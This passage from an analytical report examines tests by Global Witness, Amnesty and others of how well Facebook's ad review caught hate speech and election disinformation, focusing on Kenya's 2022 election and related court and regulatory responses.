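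Both subjects involve detecting hate speech. Ndegwa and Smith wrote that Meta reduces the distribution of posts that its technology identifies as likely hate speech. If the technology misses a hateful sentence in Amharic, the ranking system will rank the post like any other. The ad test makes such a failure more plausible, though ad review and the checks on posts may differ.

Meta asked the court to strike out the case. It argued that it is a Delaware company with no employees in Kenya, that its contractor had stopped moderating there in March 2023, that the events took place in Ethiopia, and that its terms of service send disputes to courts in California. In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), the High Court of Kenya rejected the application on 3 April. It held that it could consider what moderators in Kenya had done or failed to do, even if the effects were abroad, and referred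 the case to the chief justice to appoint a bench of at least three judges. Kenyan courts strike out only plainly hopeless claims, so the ruling does not indicate whether Facebook contributed to the killing.

Meta then went to the Court of Appeal, according to *The case Meta has fought tooth and nail to stop* by Foxglove, which supports the plaintiffs. In mid-2026, after a further hearing in Nairobi, Foxglove expected a result within months. Meanwhile the plaintiffs applied to add new evidence, and the High Court scheduled Meta's objections for 12 November 2026.

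## Kenya: twenty ads in Swahili and English before the August 2022 election

Kenya was not at war when Global Witness ran its third test, but its elections had a history of violence. Fighting between ethnic groups after the disputed presidential vote of 2007 killed more than 1,100 people, according to VOA's *Facebook Approved Hate Speech Calling for Ethnic Violence in Kenya* (2022). *Kenyas National Action Plan Against Hate Speech*, from the National Cohesion and Integration Commission (NCIC), puts the deaths at over 1,500 and the number of people displaced at about 650,000. Kenya set up the NCIC as a watchdog after that violence to reduce ethnic tension.

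On 9 August 2022 Kenyans were due to choose between Raila Odinga, who had lost four presidential elections, and the deputy president, William Ruto. Global Witness expected a tight race. More than a fifth of the population used Facebook.

### The test and the three refusals

In June 2022, Global Witness submitted ten ads in Swahili and ten in English, Kenya's two official languages, through its mock news page. It set the audience to everyone aged 18 and over. According to Nation, Global Witness gathered real hate messages for the ads, some of which had circulated on Facebook and Twitter during the 2007 violence, and translated them. The messages compared members of particular ethnic groups to animals or called for rape, slaughter and beheading.

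Jon Lloyd, a senior adviser at Global Witness, told VOA that the team sent the ads in batches of three or four. The team began with Swahili, where it expected Facebook's controls to be weaker. Facebook approved all ten Swahili ads, often within a few hours. It then refused three of the English ads under its Grammar and Profanity policy and invited Global Witness to amend them. The team corrected the grammar and removed the swear words, and Facebook approved all three, although they still contained clear hate speech.

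Accounts differ on how many ads Facebook first refused. Global Witness's report, quoted in African Business' *Kenya*, said that Facebook had approved everything "with one exception: our English language hate speech ads were initially rejected", which could mean one ad or all ten. Shahid (2022), in *Facebook’s Failure To Detect Hate Speech Continues Ahead Of Kenya Elections*, counted one. An AFP story in the Daily Monitor, *Kenya says social media won't be blocked after warning to Facebook*, says Facebook accepted "at least 19" ads, and wrongly says it broadcast them. Three is the best-supported number, because it comes from both Lloyd, who worked for the group that ran the test, and Nation, which had seen the ads.

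These refusals are more informative than most of the approvals because Facebook could not have objected to the ads' grammar and swearing without reading the words. A failure to extract text from images could explain the results in Burmese and Amharic, but it is a poor explanation for these three English ads.

Facebook approved the ads after the edits, which shows that no other check blocked them. The earlier refusal for profanity was not enough to show this, because Meta might report only the first violation it finds. Either Facebook ran no hate-speech check on these ads, or it ran one and open calls to violence did not score high enough to be rejected.

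Profanity is easier to detect than hate speech. A list of banned words will find most swearing, while a hate-speech classifier has to connect a threat or an insult with a group of people. The swear words may also have been raising the ads' hate-speech scores, so removing them could have made the ads harder to detect. Even so, an adequate filter would detect a call for beheadings that contained no swearing.

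The three refusals were all of English ads, but this is weak evidence that Facebook checked English more closely than Swahili. If Facebook had refused three of the twenty ads at random, all three would have been in English about one time in ten.

### From Meta's statement to the ultimatum

Global Witness told Meta what it had found and asked for comment. Meta answered in July, but the email went to a spam folder, so Global Witness at first said it had received no reply. It corrected this on 28 July, the day its report came out, according to WHYY.

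Meta's reply mentioned "dedicated teams of Swahili speakers" and technology for proactive detection. Swahili speakers were not needed to screen the ten ads in English. As in its reply about Ethiopia, Meta said that machines and people make mistakes, but this time it did not concede that it should have rejected the ads.

In the meantime, on 20 July, Meta had published *How Meta is Preparing for Kenya’s 2022 General Election* (Ndegwa, 2022). Ndegwa wrote that in the six months to 30 April the company had acted on more than 37,000 pieces of hate speech in Kenya on Facebook and Instagram, and on more than 42,000 pieces of content that broke its rules on violence and incitement. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Global Witness suspected that Meta had timed the statement to get ahead of the group's report.

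Like Meta's figure for Ethiopia, the Kenyan totals leave out any hate speech that Meta missed. Ndegwa's one figure specifically for ads was the roughly 36,000 submissions aimed at Kenya that Meta had rejected before they ran, because the advertiser had not completed the authorisation for political ads or had left out the "Paid for by" label. Ndegwa gave no figure for ads rejected as hate speech.

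After the statement appeared, Global Witness resubmitted two of its ads, one in each language, and Facebook approved both. If Meta had identified the test ads by then, it only had to check new submissions for copies to catch them.

The NCIC responded on 29 July at a press conference that Global Witness and Foxglove held in Nairobi. Commissioner Danvas Makori said Facebook was breaking Kenyan law and that the commission would recommend suspending it if it did not comply within seven days. According to Capital FM's *NCIC issues 7-day ultimatum to Facebook to comply with hate speech regulations* (2022), Facebook's leadership had met the commission in April and agreed to step up its moderation of election content. The commission had alerted the Communications Authority, the regulator that would receive any recommendation to suspend Facebook.

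Makori accused Facebook of a double standard, saying it moderated hate speech robustly in the United States and Europe. According to Nation's *Facebook operations risk being suspended over hate speech*, the commission also complained that Facebook kept rejecting content from the commission's own peace campaign.

The threat lasted about a day. Joe Mucheru, the minister for information and communications, wrote on Twitter that the government was not shutting down the internet and that it was "not clear" what law the commission meant to use. Fred Matiang'i, the interior minister, also ruled out a block. Bridget Andere of Access Now, a digital rights group, warned that governments might use the platforms' failures as an excuse for shutdowns.

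The campaigners did not want Facebook itself suspended either. *Facebook*, a petition Foxglove ran with Global Witness and the Kenyan Human Rights Commission, asked Meta to suspend all advertising until the election result had been verified and accepted. It also asked for the emergency measures Facebook had used in the United States around the attack on the Capitol, including changes to slow the spread of posts inciting violence. Suspending advertising would have blocked hateful ads like those in the test, but it would also have stopped honest candidates from buying ads in the last week of the campaign.

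### Did the pressure reduce hate speech?

Kenya's Supreme Court dismissed Odinga's challenge to Ruto's victory, and violence on the scale of 2007 did not follow. Foxglove's *We helped reduce hate speech on Facebook in the Kenyan election* gives part of the credit to the pressure the NCIC put on Facebook after the ad test.

Its main evidence is a letter from Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs. Clegg wrote that the report had "helped our teams to take steps to further improve the AI systems" that Meta used alongside human reviewers, so that they could "more easily find the same or similar content in the future". He also said Meta had taken down thousands of pieces of hate speech during the election.

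The letter is an unusual concession and makes it likely that the test changed something inside Meta, though the change may have been small. Clegg's sentence would be true even if Meta had only added the twenty test ads to a bank of known violations so that software could catch near-copies.

Showing that hate speech fell would require knowing how much of it users saw before and after the pressure. Meta did not publish that, and Foxglove admits in the same article that "we simply don't know" how much got onto Facebook, so the headline overstates what the article supports. The NCIC found that Facebook accounted for 80 percent of the online hate speech it flagged in the last week of March 2022, and Twitter for the rest, but that doesn't show whether the total rose or fell.

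The calm after the vote has other possible explanations. Before the ultimatum, the NCIC had already noticed less hate speech at rallies than in earlier campaigns, although Makori thought politicians had left it to bloggers and other proxies online. By then the authorities had also taken 81 social media users to court on hate-speech charges.

Later tests give some reason to doubt that Meta improved its ad review much. In October and November 2022, Facebook approved extremist ads in Norway and most of the death threats tested in the United States. Those tests used different texts in different countries, so they don't rule out an improvement in screening Kenyan hate speech.

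### Language or country

In Kenya, Facebook's hate-speech detection models let ten English ads through. Unfamiliar scripts and a shortage of training data were natural explanations for the failures in Myanmar and Ethiopia, but they don't explain this one, because English has neither problem. Facebook had praised its "super-efficient AI models to detect hate speech", a phrase that Global Witness quoted against it in the Kenyan report.

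So a shortage of data in the local language can't be the whole explanation. Global Witness ran similar tests elsewhere, including in the United States with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University. It then suggested that Meta puts more effort into moderation for users in the United States than for users in the other countries, whatever language they use.

| Test in 2022 | Content of the ads | Approved by Facebook |
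|---|---|---|
| Kenya, June | Ethnic hate speech and calls to violence | Swahili 10 of 10; English 10 of 10, three after edits |
| Norway, October | Hate speech, health disinformation, extreme dieting | Norwegian 9 of 9; English 3 of 3 |
| United States, early October | Election disinformation, sent from the UK | English 3 of 10; Spanish 2 of 10 |
| United States, two days later | The same ads, sent from the US | English 2 of 10; Spanish 5 of 10 |
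| United States, November | Death threats against election workers | English 9 of 10; Spanish 6 of 10 |

The results in Norway are hard to explain simply as neglect of poor countries. Global Witness and the campaign group SumOfUs submitted twelve ads there on 6 and 7 October, including three quotations from the manifesto of Anders Behring Breivik, who murdered 77 people in 2011. Others called for the forced sterilisation of immigrants and trans people. Facebook approved all twelve within 24 hours, two of them almost instantly. Meta replied that such ads "should not be approved" but that these had never gone live.

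Global Witness never submitted the same ads in the United States and elsewhere, which weakens the comparison. The American ads, most of which Facebook rejected, contained false information about voting, while the Kenyan ads contained hate speech. Facebook has different rules for the two, and presumably uses different software to detect them.

The American ads containing death threats are more similar to the Kenyan ads. Facebook approved fifteen of those twenty ads and all twenty of the Kenyan ones. If the true approval rate were the same in both countries, all five rejected ads would be American only about 2 percent of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

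But four of the five ads Facebook refused were in Spanish. In English, the language in which Meta should be strongest, the results for violent content were almost the same in the United States and Kenya. Facebook approved nine out of ten threats in the United States and all ten hate-speech ads in Kenya.

According to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* on the death threats, the researchers had learned from the Kenyan refusals, so they removed swearing and corrected the grammar before submitting the American threats. Those threats therefore match the edited Kenyan ads, which makes the comparison fairer than it might look. YouTube and TikTok suspended the researchers' accounts over the same threats, so detecting them was technically possible. Meta responded that its ability to deal with incitement "effectively exceeds that of other platforms". When Global Witness asked for evidence,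 Meta sent two quotations from experts in the press, one of which compared mainstream platforms with fringe sites such as Gab.

Global Witness's tests in Brazil are a better comparison for election disinformation. In August 2022 Facebook approved all ten of its ads there. Global Witness told Meta and tried again, and Facebook still approved between 20 and 50 percent of the ads, according to Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Summary of findings* on election disinformation. In a third test that October, Facebook approved half. Approval rates in the American tests that same month ranged from 20 to 50 percent.

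Much of the apparent gap between Brazil and the United States may thus be due to timing, since Meta had heard about the problem by October but not in August. This does not rule out Global Witness's explanation, because Facebook also accepted 14 of 16 "anti-democratic" ads in another of the group's Brazilian tests. The difference between countries is clear for YouTube, which in October rejected every disinformation ad in the United States and accepted every one in Brazil, according to Global Witness's review of the year.

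Meta's own documents give the best support for the idea that it favoured some countries. *Kenya* (2022), a statement by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, cites papers leaked in October 2021 which showed that Facebook sorted countries into "tiers" to decide how much moderation each would get around elections. Some countries had no classifiers for hate speech or misinformation, and only selected ones had dedicated language experts. Meta's public policy director for Africa, Kojo Boakye, told The Washington Post that its approach there was "no different than anywhere else in the world". That is hard to reconcile with a system of tiers, unless Meta had abandoned it by 2022.

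The combination of an ad's language and country can also affect whether a classifier flags it. A classifier trained mostly on American posts may recognise a slur against Mexicans but not the name of a Kenyan ethnic group. It might then not score a violent sentence about that group as hate speech, because it would detect no protected target. A filter for incitement should still have caught the calls for slaughter.

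Global Witness could have tested this directly by submitting identical English ads to audiences in Kenya and the United States on the same day, along with a second batch in which only the names of the groups were changed. Its claim that Meta invests more in the United States is plausible, but without such a test, the leaked documents support it better than the ads do.

### The appeal to the Oversight Board

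In March 2023 Global Witness took the results from all these countries to Meta's Oversight Board. It asked the Board to answer questions that an outsider with a test account can't: whether the failures were systemic, what caused them, whether Meta's efforts in each country and language were in proportion to the risks there, and how well ad review worked after publication. It asked the Board to examine both the accuracy of the machine-learning systems and the working conditions of human reviewers.

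The appeal did not fit the Board's formal procedure, which deals with decisions about particular posts, because Global Witness was complaining about a pattern. It also could not supply a case number, because Meta had banned its test accounts. Global Witness argued that it had followed the spirit of the rules by raising the matter with Meta first.

The procedure is built for questions like the one in a 2025 Kenyan case. Meta removed a user's comment on Kenyan politics as hateful conduct because it used a term for a group of voters that Meta had designated as a slur. The Oversight Board overturned the removal in *Excessive Ban Suppressed Kenyan Political Speech*, finding that the term should not have counted as a slur at the time. Meta welcomed the decision, which it dates to 9 December, in *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025). The removal was the opposite of Meta's mistake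 in the ad test, when it approved calls to violence once the swear words were gone.

### Amnesty's test in Brazil, August 2026

Amnesty International used much the same method before Brazil's presidential election of 4 October 2026. Its researchers submitted 15 ads in Brazilian Portuguese from London, using an account that had not confirmed its identity with Meta (*Brazil*, 2026). Fourteen contained election disinformation, such as wrong instructions for voting, claims of fraud and calls for a military takeover. The other was a neutral ad about the election.

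Facebook accepted eight of the fourteen disinformation ads and rejected no ads for being false. It held back the other six, along with the neutral ad, because they appeared to concern politics and the account had not verified its identity.

The neutral ad is the most useful part of the design, and Global Witness had nothing like it in Kenya. Facebook rejected this harmless ad for the same stated reason as the six others, so the rejections can't count as detection of disinformation. They show only that ad review recognised a political subject. We don't know whether Facebook would have approved the six ads from a verified account. The pass rate for the disinformation would be 57 percent if it had rejected them all and 100 percent if it had approved them all.

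This also casts doubt on the American results from 2022. Those ads came from accounts without authorisation too, so some of the refusals that Global Witness interpreted as partial success against disinformation may have been unrelated to the ads' claims.

In its check for political subjects, Facebook held back five of the seven ads that portrayed opponents as criminals, traitors or illegitimate, but let through three of the four that called for the military to take power. Perhaps the names of politicians make an ad easier to recognise as political. Amnesty wrote to Meta on 21 July and had received no answer when it published.

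Amnesty's result is good evidence that Meta's ad review still approved obvious violations of its rules in 2026, in a major language and weeks before a national election. But Amnesty didn't test hate speech, so Meta could have become much better at detecting it since 2022 and still have failed. Software can't identify a false polling date unless it has the correct one, whereas a call to kill members of an ethnic group is recognisable from its words alone.
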